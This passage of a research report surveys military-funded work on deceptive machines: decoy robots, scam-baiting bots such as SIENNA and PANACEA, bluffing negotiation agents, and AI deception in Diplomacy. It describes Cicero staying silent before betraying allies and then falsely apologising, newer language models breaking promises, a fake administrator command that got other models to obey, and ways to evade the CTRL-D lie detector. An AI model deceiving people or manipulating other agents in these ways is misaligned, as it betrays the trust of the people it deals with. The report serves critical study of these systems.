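On 20 August 2026 Washington Headquarters Services, which handles much of the Pentagon's administration, posted a funding notice for related work, *National Center for Narrative Intelligence (NCNI)* (2026). The grant will pay for workforce training, research infrastructure, collaborative networks and "strategic analysis" for the department's leaders. The notice sets both the minimum and the maximum for a single award at $6 million, though press coverage described the sum as up to $6 million.

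It is less clear who will receive the $6 million. The center has been at the University of Mississippi, in Oxford, since 2023. *Wicker Applauds Passage of Appropriations Bills*, from the Office of Senator Roger Wicker, lists the money among Mississippi's gains from the 2026 defense budget and names that university as one of the center's founders. *Usa, il Pentagono investe sei milioni di dollari nell'analisi delle narrazioni* (2026), from the Italian news site Notizie Geopolitiche, also reports that the money was for the Oxford center. Yet the notice, as posted in August, lists Mississippi State University, a separate institution, as the only eligible applicant. It also refers to establishing the center, although one already exists.

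The notice may contain a mistake, or the work may be moving. Some evidence points to a change at the University of Mississippi. The university's *New Centers, Institute Position UM as Leader in National Security* (2025) announced a new Center for Information Advantage and Effectiveness under Andrea Hickerson and a new security institute under Wes Jennings. Hickerson and Jennings had been named co-directors of the narrative center two years earlier, but the announcement does not mention that center.

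"Narrative intelligence" here means using people and AI software to find patterns in large numbers of articles and posts, and to trace where a story came from. Joe Stradinger came up with the idea for the center. He heads EdgeTheory, a Mississippi company that sells such software and became the center's technology partner. He stood to gain from saying that governments need narrative intelligence, though he may well be right.

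The University of Mississippi's *UM Launching Nation's First Center for Narrative Intelligence* (2023) included the assurance that "We're not here to shape narratives; we're here to understand narratives". The center's later description of itself, the National Center for Narrative Intelligence's *About the Center*, lists teaching leaders "how to effectively tell stories" among its services. Such teaching can be harmless, as when a public health office learns to explain a vaccine well, but it is a form of persuasion, so the assurance no longer covers everything the center offers.

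Notizie Geopolitiche raised the same question about where studying opinion becomes shaping it. It also warned that analysts must distinguish foreign operations from spontaneous opinion and legitimate criticism, and that a large volume of posts does not prove that anyone changed their mind. The article stressed Chinese influence operations, which the notice does not mention.

The grant is an earmark, meaning Congress set the money aside for a particular project. SMISC's teams had to compete for their funding, and in 2015 they had to find 39 bots that someone else had already identified. The Mississippi notice allows only one applicant, describes the work in one sentence, and sets no accuracy target or outside test.

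## Machines built to deceive for a defensive purpose

Besides the software in the last two sections, which mostly detects deception, military sponsors have funded machines that deceive. The Office of Naval Research funded robots that mislead a pursuer, DARPA funded bots that pose as gullible victims to keep fraudsters talking, and the Army funded simulated people who bluff in negotiations so that trainees can practise against them. All three have a plausible protective use, but each works by giving someone a false belief, so whether its use is acceptable depends largely on who is deceived.

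### Robots that lay a false trail

Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, imagined a valuable robot at a military base that attackers are about to overrun. The robot has to hide and send the attackers the wrong way. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) describes how the robot could calculate when a trick would benefit it and which trick to use. An earlier paper, Wagner and Arkin (2009), credits a Navy project on teams of unmanned vehicles.

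They set two conditions for a robot to deceive. Its interests must conflict with the other party's, since otherwise the truth would serve both. Its results must also depend on what the other party does, since otherwise it would gain nothing from the deception.

The robot starts from a table of what each side gains or loses from every pair of actions. From this it computes one score for dependence and another for agreement. An agreement score of 1 means that both sides want the same thing, and −1 means that one side's gain is the other's loss. In the examples, a situation qualifies for deception if dependence is above 0.49 and agreement is below −0.33. A purely competitive game qualifies, with dependence of 0.5 and agreement of −1. A situation like lending money to a friend has dependence of 1, but its agreement score of 0.2 is too high to qualify.

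Wagner and Arkin say a situation that passes this test "warrants" deception, but the test only identifies situations where deception could benefit the deceiver. It has no term for whether the other party has done anything wrong, so a car dealer and a customer haggling over the price could be a situation that passes.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hider chose one of three corridors at random and planted false tracks, sounds or heat, using a probability model to predict the seeker's reaction. For example, if all three kinds of evidence pointed to the right-hand corridor, the model gave a 93% chance that the seeker would go there. But a seeker without a camera would not notice tracks, so the researchers let the hider ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, which the seeker answered truthfully. The hider escaped in 78% of runs with no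 questions and 95% with three. These rates should be compared with 67%, the rate at which the hider would escape a seeker that chose a corridor at random.

They then used two small wheeled robots with webcams. The hider drove toward one hiding place, knocked over colored markers on the way, then turned off to another. The seeker searched the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials. This is weak evidence, since a seeker that guessed at random would do at least as badly in about 30% of such experiments. The 13 trials in which the hider left the trail it had planned are stronger evidence. The seeker went wrong in all 13, which would happen by luck about once in 200 experiments. All five failures to deceive the seeker happened because the hider knocked over the wrong markers or missed them.

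However, the seeker treated every trail as genuine, and it could not learn from being fooled because each hunt was a single encounter. A soldier who had followed one false trail would probably distrust the next. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that the deception may have succeeded because the opponent was weak.

Arkin's laboratory also modeled deception on animal behavior, work he describes in Nijholt's *Computational Deception and Noncooperation* (2012), a collection of short articles. Squirrels visit empty food stores when a thief is watching, and simulated robots that copied them delayed the discovery of their real stores. In another simulation, birds ganged up on a predator. Weak birds that bluffed strength helped the group if they brought it up to the size needed to drive the predator away. In smaller groups, complete honesty kept more birds alive.

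In a press release from Georgia Tech, Arkin said the team had been concerned about the ethics of this research "from the very beginning". Wagner and Arkin warned that people could use the techniques for "nefarious purposes", and urged professional societies to consider rules before such robots became common. They expected others to develop the techniques anyway. Arkin thought deception had a valuable role in robotic warfare, citing Sun Tzu and Machiavelli, and worried more about the results spreading beyond the military.

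Wagner and Arkin published their deception algorithm openly and proposed civilian uses for it. A rescue robot might deceive a panicking victim to calm them, or a care robot might deceive a trauma patient to win cooperation. Deceiving the people a robot is supposed to help is harder to defend than hiding from an enemy. Wagner and Arkin's call for discussion appears sincere, but they did not build any limit into the robot's decision rule.

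### Keeping a scammer talking

DARPA's *Active Social Engineering Defense (ASED)* (2017), the solicitation for that program, stated that more than 80% of cyberattacks begin by exploiting people rather than flaws in computers. Under the plan, a bot investigating an attacker could, for instance, offer a disposable account in exchange for identifying information. If the attacker revealed nothing, the bot was to keep the conversation going to waste the attacker's time. A separate team would recruit people to attack a test range built on a real organization's e-mail and phone systems.

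*Personalized Autonomous Agents Countering Social Engineering Attacks (PANACEA)* (Masoumzadeh, Zemel and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the funded systems. Classifiers examine each incoming message's technical headers and wording, along with the sender's usual habits. A component called a decider combines the classifiers' scores into a verdict of friend or foe.

If the verdict is foe, the software looks for the "ask" (what the sender wants the recipient to do) and the promised gain or threatened loss that goes with it. In one example, school employees receive an e-mail about a possible 20% discount on their phone bills. The ask is to click a link, and the gain is the discount.

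The software then plans a reply to the ask and turns the plan into sentences. In the example, the bot writes that the website isn't opening and asks whether it has the right link. The reply contains a link meant to help unmask the attacker.

If the attacker answers, the software searches the reply for clues such as a location or an organization. It stores these clues in a database that links messages from the same attacker, and passes the results to its other components and to the people who build further defenses.

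In DARPA's evaluation, the components that judged friend or foe were 90% accurate. The bots kept conversations going for an average of five turns across 15 threads. Evaluators who did not know whether they were writing to a person or a bot rated PANACEA 1.9 on a scale from 1 (bot) to 3 (human), which was the best score among five teams but slightly closer to "bot" than to "human".

In a separate test on 20 e-mails, PANACEA found only 41% of the asks, and 67% of those it identified were correct. When it found nothing to respond to, it replied with a request for clarification. A confused victim might do the same, so posing as one hides some of the software's weaknesses. PANACEA's researchers generated replies with GPT-2, an early language model, and a current model would write far more convincingly.

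A team led by the defense contractor Raytheon BBN gave its bot more of a strategy. Krisler, Reed and colleagues (2022), in *Strategies for Investigating and Eliciting Information from Nuanced Attackers (SIENNA)*, built the conversation around "quests", tasks that the bot sets the scammer. An easy quest is to name a time zone. A harder one is to redo a document with different margins because the office manager insists. The hardest require the scammer to leave the computer, for example to find better phone reception. The bot updates an estimate of the scammer's trust, from 0 to 1, and sets harder quests as it rises. The researchers counted on the sunk cost fallacy, expecting scammers who had already put in hours to be reluctant to give up.

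Over the program, the share of captured details that were correct rose from 71% to 89%. The quality of the conversation depended heavily on the script. Evaluators rated about 42% of messages good in spring 2021 and 75% that fall, after the team had written more material in the voice of a student. The share fell in 2022, when the test attacks covered new subjects, such as flowers for Mother's Day. Because the attacks were staged, the scores don't show how many real fraudsters such a bot would identify, or whether keeping them busy would spare other victims.

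### Virtual people who bluff

The Army and the University of Southern California founded the Institute for Creative Technologies in 1999 (Belman, *ARL research fellow explores virtual humans research*, 2014). One of its specialties is virtual humans, animated characters that converse with trainees. Traum's *Spoken Dialogue Models for Virtual Humans* (2009) lists Army-sponsored characters for bargaining and multiparty negotiation. Officers who have to deal with uncooperative or dishonest people would get poor practice from a character that always cooperated and told the truth.

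Jonathan Gratch, who directed the virtual humans research, had a personal reason to study haggling. USC Viterbi's *Let's Make a (Virtual) Deal* says he dreaded it so much that he bought his first car from a company with fixed prices. He, Zahra Nazari and Emmanuel Johnson later studied how to bluff in a negotiation while seeming fair. The Army and the National Science Foundation paid for the study, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal*.

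An invented example shows how such a bluff can work. A trainee and a program are dividing a painting, a clock and a lamp. The trainee values them at 10, 6 and 4 points. The program values them at 6, 10 and 4, but claims its values are the same as the trainee's. It then offers to give up the painting if it can have the clock and the lamp. On the claimed values, each side gets 10 points and the program appears to have given up the item it values most, but it actually gets 14 points. Had the trainee known this, she could have asked for the painting and the lamp, which would have given her 14 points and the program 10.

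According to USC Today, the purpose was to help future leaders notice when the other negotiator is bluffing. That is a good reason to build a machine that bluffs, and trainees who know the exercise may include bluffing have accepted it, much as poker players do. But the study's title, *The Misrepresentation Game: How to Win at Negotiation While Seeming Like a Nice Guy*, describes the skill from the bluffer's side, and a trainee who learns to recognize the trick also learns to do it. To find out whether the training protects people, researchers would have to compare how well trained and untrained negotiators do against human opponents who bluff.

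### Who is on the receiving end

Wagner and Arkin's two conditions don't distinguish defense from attack, because a fraudster meets both. His interests conflict with his victim's, and his income depends on what the victim does. A more useful test is whether the person deceived is the attacker and the deception goes no further than is needed to stop the attack and identify him.

A decoy that lies to a thief counts as defensive. For example, a man writes to a pensioner, posing as her bank, and a bot replies in her name that she can't find her card. He started the exchange, he can end it by leaving her alone, and the false belief loses him only time and the chance to rob her. The software doesn't need to change. However, he may be writing from a hijacked account, so some of the details the bot collects could belong to another victim.

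Now suppose the man is a real customer of a small firm, and the software has misclassified him. The bot stalls, invents technical problems, and asks for his phone number and perhaps a photograph of him holding a sign with his name. The software is working as designed, but it is deceiving an innocent person and collecting his personal details.

Such mistakes could be common. In two collections used to test PANACEA, about one message in five was malicious. If the 90% accuracy applies equally to good and bad messages, about 3 in 10 flagged messages would be innocent. In a mailbox where one message in a hundred is malicious, 11 in 12 flagged messages would be innocent. During one ASED evaluation, the system misclassified an automated service as an attacker, and SIENNA exchanged hundreds of messages with it.

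To protect the customer, engineers would have to change the step between detection and reply. SIENNA has no check of its own, because its designers assumed that other teams' software had correctly identified every attacker. The bot could first ask honestly for proof of identity and lie only if the sender failed to provide it. DARPA had already suggested in its solicitation that senders be asked for something only they and the recipient would know, and one of PANACEA's deciders could make a similar check. The system would also need a rule for deleting an innocent person's details and a way for that person to reach a human. Krisler and colleagues recommended alerting a person when the bot was struggling, but they did so to avoid losing the target.

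The hardest case is the same software aimed at a foreign public that has attacked nobody. SIENNA's developers had already made some of the changes this would require. They call a bot "defensive" if it answers a message and "offensive" if it writes first, whatever its purpose. They called adding the offensive mode "a straightforward task", since little changed except the opening message. They wrote a set of offensive scripts about renewing a car warranty, and another ASED team wrote one that uses a fake court summons to steal personal information. These are all scripts for fraud, though they could be useful for testing defenses.

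An agency that wanted to use SIENNA abroad would replace the attack detector with a list of recipients. It would also need new scripts, which people who can't program could write in the project's editing tool, and modules for understanding languages other than English. Krisler and colleagues recommended adding languages and using social media and public records to fill out "target portfolios". In a stress test, one installation produced about three replies a second, a rate of roughly 260,000 a day, so capacity would not be a serious obstacle.

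SIENNA's goal would be harder to change. Its score is based on the details it extracts, and its trust estimate predicts whether someone will keep cooperating. Neither measures whether a conversation about an election or a war has changed anyone's mind. So modest changes could make the software a tool for phishing foreigners, but using it for propaganda would require a new measure of success and evidence that its conversations persuade people. In an extension of their project, PANACEA's researchers collected more than 100 million tweets to track attitudes to COVID-19, but they analyzed the posts without replying to them.

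## Agents that negotiate and betray in the game Diplomacy

The bots in the previous section collected details from staged scammers, but nobody measured whether the bots changed anyone's mind. The board game Diplomacy allows that kind of measurement. Players bargain in private and then write down orders for their armies and fleets, so a researcher can compare what they said with what they did.

### How the game works

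In Diplomacy, seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey just before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. Each center a player holds supports one army or fleet. Everyone starts with three or four centers, and a player who reaches 18 wins outright. Each spring and fall, the players talk in pairs and then submit their orders at the same time.

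Diplomacy has no dice, and all units are equally strong, so a French army in Burgundy can't push a German army out of Munich by itself. It can if an Italian army in Tyrolia supports the attack and nobody supports the defender. Players therefore need their rivals' help, but nothing obliges a rival to keep a promise. Lying is part of the game, though good players do it sparingly because their victims remember.

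Players can deceive each other even in gunboat, a variant of Diplomacy that bans messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with the technology company Meta on its Diplomacy programs, describes one such game. He played Austria against Diplodocus, a Meta program playing Italy. Diplodocus entered one of his home centers, which looked like an act of war, but then repeatedly ordered its units to support his. These orders had no tactical use, and he took them as an offer of alliance. Once he had left himself a little exposed, the program "immediately launched a crippling attack".

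### SHADE and FACT

SHADE, the DARPA program introduced earlier, gave seven teams 18 months to build agents that play the full game, including negotiation. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the teams had to develop a formal language for negotiating agreements. They also had to build a store of knowledge that included each agent's intentions, so that researchers could analyze deception and coercion. This record is also useful for oversight because outsiders can check an agent's messages against its plans.

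Justin Drake, of the Texas computing center that hosted the work, told Cunningham that DARPA wanted to know whether AI could engage in "negotiation, coercion, and alliance formation" with people and other programs. One mundane obstacle was the timing of messages. Jordan Boyd-Graber, who led the Maryland team, explained that a person who gets no reply may send one or two more messages but not 20, and that computers lack this sense of timing. The program ended with a tournament between two people and five bots, but Cunningham does not give the scores.

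Boyd-Graber defended the work as a way to build an "immune system" against online deception. That argument depends on whether the work leads to usable defenses. He also said that other people would do the research if his team didn't, but this argument is weak by itself because it would excuse almost any research.

One attempt at a defense was part of Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT), which DARPA announced in 2023. DARPA worried that because companies make chatbots easy to use, people would accept their answers uncritically. *Military researchers ask industry to use dialogue*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes the same concern about soldiers who follow an AI recommendation without considering the consequences. DARPA wanted software that could detect when to slow a conversation down with "friction," such as the question "Have you explored other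 options?"

The University of Maryland lists Jonathan May as the leader of its FACT project. He had also worked on the Maryland team's SHADE project. The researchers continued to use Diplomacy, where friction could be a warning that an ally's offer looks too good to be true.

### How Cicero plans and talks

The best-known program for the full game is Cicero, from Meta, which paid for all the work and released the code. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, introduced it in 2022. Cicero combines a language model that writes the messages with a planner that chooses the moves.

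The language model learned from about 12.9 million messages in 40,408 online games. If it had only imitated those messages, it would have produced plausible talk unconnected to any plan. The researchers therefore labelled each training message with an "intent", the orders that its sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation stopped there. During a game, the planner supplies the intent and the language model writes a message to match. For instance, if the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, the message may ask Austria to support that move.

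The planner first has to predict what the other players will do. It uses a value function, a learned estimate of how well a player will do from a given position and set of moves. It also uses a model of what people usually do in that position after that conversation. To combine the two, it assumes that each player tries to maximize:

expected value − λ × (distance from what people usually do)

The number λ sets how much weight the prediction gives to human habit. If the other players' moves are fixed, the predicted probability of a move is proportional to its probability among human players times *e*^(value/λ).

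In an invented example, people in England's position retreat 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and retreating is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. With λ = 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%, close to the human rate. It rises to 40% with λ = 0.1 and to 97% with λ = 0.02. Cicero used a smaller λ to choose its own moves than to predict other players' moves, so its own moves could differ more from typical human play than the ones it predicted for others.

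Messages affect Cicero's plan because they change what other players are likely to do next. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and it withdraws its own fleet. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and defends the coast. If England agrees only on condition that France vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because vacating both would leave it too vulnerable. The planner gives little weight to a promise when breaking it would clearly benefit the other player, and it has no separate component for detecting lies.

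Finally, filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent, or would lower Cicero's expected score if the recipient read them.

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league without telling opponents that a bot was in their particular game. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

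### Silence before an attack

Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero "largely honest", and its design partly supports this. The program writes each message to match the move it currently plans to make. But it recalculates its plan whenever a message arrives, so it may promise the move it has planned and later make a different one.

The filter that protects Cicero's score also produced something close to a tactic. When Cicero planned to attack an ally, every honest message about the plan would have warned the victim, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero stopped writing. According to Zijlstra, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, after a move that its ally disliked, Cicero often began the next round with an apology, writing that it had not seen the ally's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from its training games, where people often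 write such things after a silence. Allies frequently forgave the move and kept cooperating, at least the first time.

The program kept its ally ignorant of the plan by staying silent, then falsely apologized for missing a message it had processed. This behavior came from imitating people and from a filter that judged messages by their effect on the score, so nobody had to program it. A check that compared only promised moves with actual moves would not catch it.

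### The 2024 study of Cicero's persuasion

Cicero's league results did not show whether it won by talking or by moving its pieces well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of negotiation and strategy in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), with DARPA funding. They ran 24 games, which produced 27,665 messages. Each game had two to four human players, who knew that bots were taking part, and Cicero played the remaining seats.

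Before each round of talks, the human players entered the moves they were planning, and the software logged Cicero's plan. Another program then extracted promised and suggested moves from the messages. This allowed two simple definitions:

- A commitment is broken if a player promises a move and that move is not among the player's final orders.
- A persuasion attempt succeeds if the suggested move is among the recipient's final orders but was not in the recipient's original plan.

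A player who promises a move in a message breaks the promise if that player's final orders do not include the move. A player who suggests a move succeeds if the recipient's final orders include it and the recipient's original plan did not.

Suppose England suggests that Germany move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden instead, England has persuaded it. If Germany attacks Norway, it has broken its commitment.

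| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 35 of 2,276 (1.5%) |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 53 of 6,960 (0.8%) |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 63 of 5,151 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 77 of 13,319 (0.6%) |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, although its suggestions changed people's moves only about half as often as suggestions from other people did. In another experiment, seven copies of Cicero played 180 games against each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 supply centers, while the most useful form of communication added 0.2, too little to distinguish from zero. Cicero's advantage over people therefore seems to have come mainly from its planning.

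The 10.9% figure may underestimate Cicero's persuasive skill, because players were looking for bots and became good at spotting them. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of its messages, but in only 7.1% of messages from other people. Some of its suggestions may have failed because of this distrust, and a bot that passed as human might have done better. The measure also counts suggestions that a player may have heard from someone else, and it misses messages that convince a player to keep an existing plan.

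The broken-commitment figures are less reliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the commitments the software flagged as broken really were, and it found 71% of all broken commitments. It could not recognize a false promise of alliance that named no moves, and it counted honest changes of mind as broken commitments.

People labelled 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 of them to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all human messages, but people sent far more messages to Cicero. The labelled lies made up 5.3% of messages to Cicero and 2.0% of messages to other people, so players did lie more to the machine, though the gap is smaller than in the published percentages. Players correctly identified only five of the 45 lies they told one another, and wrongly suspected well over 100 truthful messages.

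Cicero dates from 2022, and its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The study shows that Cicero could win without being very persuasive, but it leaves open how persuasive a similar planner would be with a current language model.

### Bait, switch and edge

If people miss most lies, software might help them catch more. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called CTRL-D, built with FACT funding. When one player asks another to make a particular move, CTRL-D uses Cicero's value function to estimate what would happen if the request were a trick.

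Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be the estimated value to the possible victim when the victim makes move *x* and the possible deceiver makes move *y*. *D*(*x*, *y*) is the value to the deceiver. The detector then calculates:

bait = *V*(requested move, promised move) − *V*(victim's own plan, promised move)

switch = *V*(requested move, promised move) − *V*(requested move, betrayal)

edge = *D*(requested move, betrayal) − *D*(victim's own plan, betrayal)

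Bait is what the victim would gain by accepting the offer if the other player kept the promise. Switch is what the victim would lose if the other player broke it. Edge is how much the victim's cooperation would add to the value of the betrayal.

Suppose Italy has an army in Piedmont, next to the French supply center of Marseilles, where France is planning to keep an army. Italy suggests that they attack Germany together. France would send its army to Burgundy, and Italy promises to send its own to Tyrolia. Italy could instead march into Marseilles. The following payoffs are invented:

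| French move | Italian move | Value to France | Value to Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgundy, as requested | Tyrolia, as promised | 30 | 21 |
| Stay in Marseilles | Tyrolia, as promised | 22 | 18 |
| Burgundy, as requested | Attack Marseilles | 12 | 28 |
| Stay in Marseilles | Attack Marseilles | 20 | 16 |

The bait is 30 − 22 = 8, so the offer is attractive to France if Italy is honest. The switch is 30 − 12 = 18. The edge is 28 − 16 = 12, so Italy would benefit if France accepted and Italy then attacked.

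But these numbers measure only whether Italy would gain from lying, and they would be the same if Italy were sincere. CTRL-D therefore combines them with a numerical representation of the message's wording and passes both to a classifier trained on messages that players had labelled as lies or truths.

### How well the detector worked

The test used 1,000 messages from games between people, of which 80 were lies. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. For comparison, the researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 each message, the board position and the moves Cicero predicted for the sender, and asked it whether the sender was being deceptive.

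| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95% | 24% |
| CTRL-D with errors in reading the moves corrected by hand | 96% | 30% |
| An earlier neural network | 26% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1, asked directly | 9.5% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, comparing promised with predicted moves | 15% | 6.5% |

When asked directly whether messages were deceptive, Llama flagged 45.5% of them, including 412 true ones. This was little better than chance, since flagging the same share at random would have caught about 45% of the lies with a precision of 8%. Llama tended to treat any difference between a message and Cicero's prediction as deceit, although a good player often has several reasonable moves. These results come from one small model used in one way, so they provide little evidence about the much stronger models now available.

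CTRL-D's 95% precision was measured on only 20 flagged messages, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%. The training and test messages also came from the same 12 games, so the classifier may have learned something about those particular players. When reviewers compared proposals in Meta's larger collection with the senders' final orders, they confirmed 73% of the classifier's warnings. Precision would fall further where lies are rarer, because of the base-rate effect explained earlier.

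CTRL-D raised only one false alarm in the first test. Germany proposed a plan to Russia, promised not to interfere, and kept its word. CTRL-D flagged the promise as a lie because it correctly detected that Germany could gain in the short term by betraying Russia.

The detector also missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of those cases, it found no proposed moves to evaluate. A message like "Let's be friends" from a player planning an attack contains no move for CTRL-D to check. Wongkamjan and colleagues argue that rare but reliable warnings are still useful, which is reasonable if players understand how rare they are. But a player who takes the absence of a warning as reassurance could become more trusting. The researchers did not test the warnings on people during a game, so nobody knows whether this harm would outweigh the benefit.

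### Using the formulas to deceive

A deceiver could make the same calculations before sending an offer. In the example, Italy might consider three requests to France, again with invented numbers:

| Request to France | Bait | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Move from Marseilles to Burgundy and attack Germany | 8 | 12 |
| Move from Marseilles to Spain | −4 | 12 |
| Keep the army in Marseilles and send a fleet against England | 5 | 0 |

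The second request would also leave Marseilles empty, but France has no reason to agree. The third appeals to France but doesn't help Italy take Marseilles. The first offers France something and gives Italy an opening, so it is the best of the three for a deceiver. A program with a value function could rank thousands of offers this way, and a detector could use the same values to flag the first offer as suspicious.

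The formulas leave out how likely France is to agree. Let *q* be the chance that France moves to Burgundy. Italy's expected value is 28*q* + 16(1 − *q*) if it attacks Marseilles and 21*q* + 18(1 − *q*) if it keeps its promise and moves to Tyrolia. Attacking is better only if *q* is above 2/9, or about 22%. To estimate *q*, a deceiver would have to know how much France trusts Italy, what other players have told France, and how the wording of the offer affects the decision. The study of Cicero shows that excellent planning does not guarantee success at this.

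A deceiver would also have to account for damage to its reputation. Cicero learned its value function in games without dialogue, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the program did not model how its messages would affect relationships over a whole game. An edge of 12 could therefore overstate the benefit of betraying a player who will warn the others.

Cicero could learn a value function because Diplomacy has fixed rules, a limited set of legal moves and a score, and because a computer can play it repeatedly. Outside the game, no such function is available. For example, someone trying to influence an election has no comparable way to calculate what a voter gains from believing a message, or what the sender gains if the voter acts on it.

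The published formulas are three subtractions, so they give little extra help to someone who already has Cicero's value function. A deceiver might get more use from CTRL-D itself by testing offers against it, as a forger can test images against a detector. The easiest way to evade CTRL-D is to make a false promise without naming a move, which requires no software.

### What newer language models do

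Cicero had to train on tens of thousands of Diplomacy games, but by 2025 ordinary language models could play from a written description of the board. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released by 2025, each playing France in 20 games against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, with OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 at the top. The game's software still rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid.

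Devstral-Small won three of 10 games as France with the basic prompt and nine of 10 with a prompt that urged it to attack, so a low score can reflect a poor prompt as much as a weak model.

Exchanging messages did not clearly help o3, the best player. It beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 points with them, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations with its allies made o3 less likely to take their land.

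They also tested persuasion directly by making every other power consider Turkey an enemy and telling the model playing Turkey which method to use to improve relations. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy almost never worked. Lies worked 11% of the time, and apologies also did better than reasoned argument. The most successful method, at 31%, was inserting a fake administrator command that told the recipient to obey. All the recipients were copies of Mistral-Small, a small language model. A person would be unlikely to obey such a command, so the 31% figure reflects a weakness in the software rather than skill at persuading people.

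Four of the models also broke many promises. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. All four kept most promises to stay neutral but broke 60% to 78% of promises to support another player's unit or join an attack.

The two studies measured broken promises differently, so these rates do not mean that current models are 50 times as deceptive as Cicero. The Cicero study counted broken commitments as a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise, whereas this study counted them as a share of promises. This study also judged only the promise that another model, GPT-4o, selected as the clearest in each round. It counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the cases may be incompetence. To show deception, the researchers would have had to compare each promise with the model's private plan at the time.

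Another line of research tries to make models negotiate more like successful people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025), which also had DARPA funding, used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from about 4,000 games between people, including compliments, apologies and discussion of moves. All eight were positively correlated with gaining supply centers, and discussion of moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. A classifier could use the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centers with about 61% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

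This doesn't show that compliments win territory, because a player with strong allies and good prospects has more to discuss and more people to be pleasant to. Li and colleagues then trained three models on 18,420 messages from players who went on to gain centers. The models' mix of tactics became more like that of human players, particularly in building rapport, but the researchers did not test whether the models won more games or persuaded more people.

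There is less evidence on the models of 2026. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a Diplomacy game in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 spread its units over three fronts and stayed at five supply centers for 13 phases. An agent the researchers trained reached six. The comparison illustrates the trained agent's strengths, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 usually plays.

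Experiments outside Diplomacy suggest that newer models readily announce one action and take another. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models stated what they would do in simple games and then chose their moves. By one measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 68%. By another, the rates in groups of three were 13% and 22%, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a lie.

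In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Without being told to deceive, the models signaled actions they did not plan to take. This is closer to deception than a broken promise is, because the signal already differs from the plan when the model sends it. But the models in both experiments dealt with other models, so the results can't be compared with Cicero's 10.9% success rate in persuading people.

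## Military influence operations and the automation they seek

Unlike Diplomacy players, who know that their opponents may lie, the civilians targeted by military influence operations usually don't know who is talking to them. Social media companies, researchers and reporters have exposed several American operations since 2022, which show what the military had trouble doing before it asked for more automation.

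### The accounts that Twitter and Meta removed

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. The companies gave some of the data to outside researchers. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) covers 299,566 tweets by 146 accounts, along with 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Some of the Twitter accounts belonged to an open US government program, the Trans-Regional Web Initiative. The others were covert and used computer-generated faces, posed as independent news outlets, and criticized Russia, China and Iran.

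Hardly anyone responded. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. In the cascade model described earlier, messages shared this rarely barely spread. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data were open about their connection to the US military. Two of the sham news outlets produced Facebook videos with hundreds of thousands of views, but one of these videos was a non-political clip about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

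Accounts in three of the four regional groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute. This timing suggests that they used scheduling software, but it does not show that software wrote the messages.

Neither company publicly said who ran the accounts, and a Pentagon spokesman would neither confirm nor deny that the military did (Malay Mail, 2022). Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) provided stronger evidence. Reporters reviewed an internal document from X, formerly Twitter, that traced more than 150 phony accounts to Tampa, Florida. US Central Command, which oversees operations in the Middle East and Central Asia, ran them there with its contractors.

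### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

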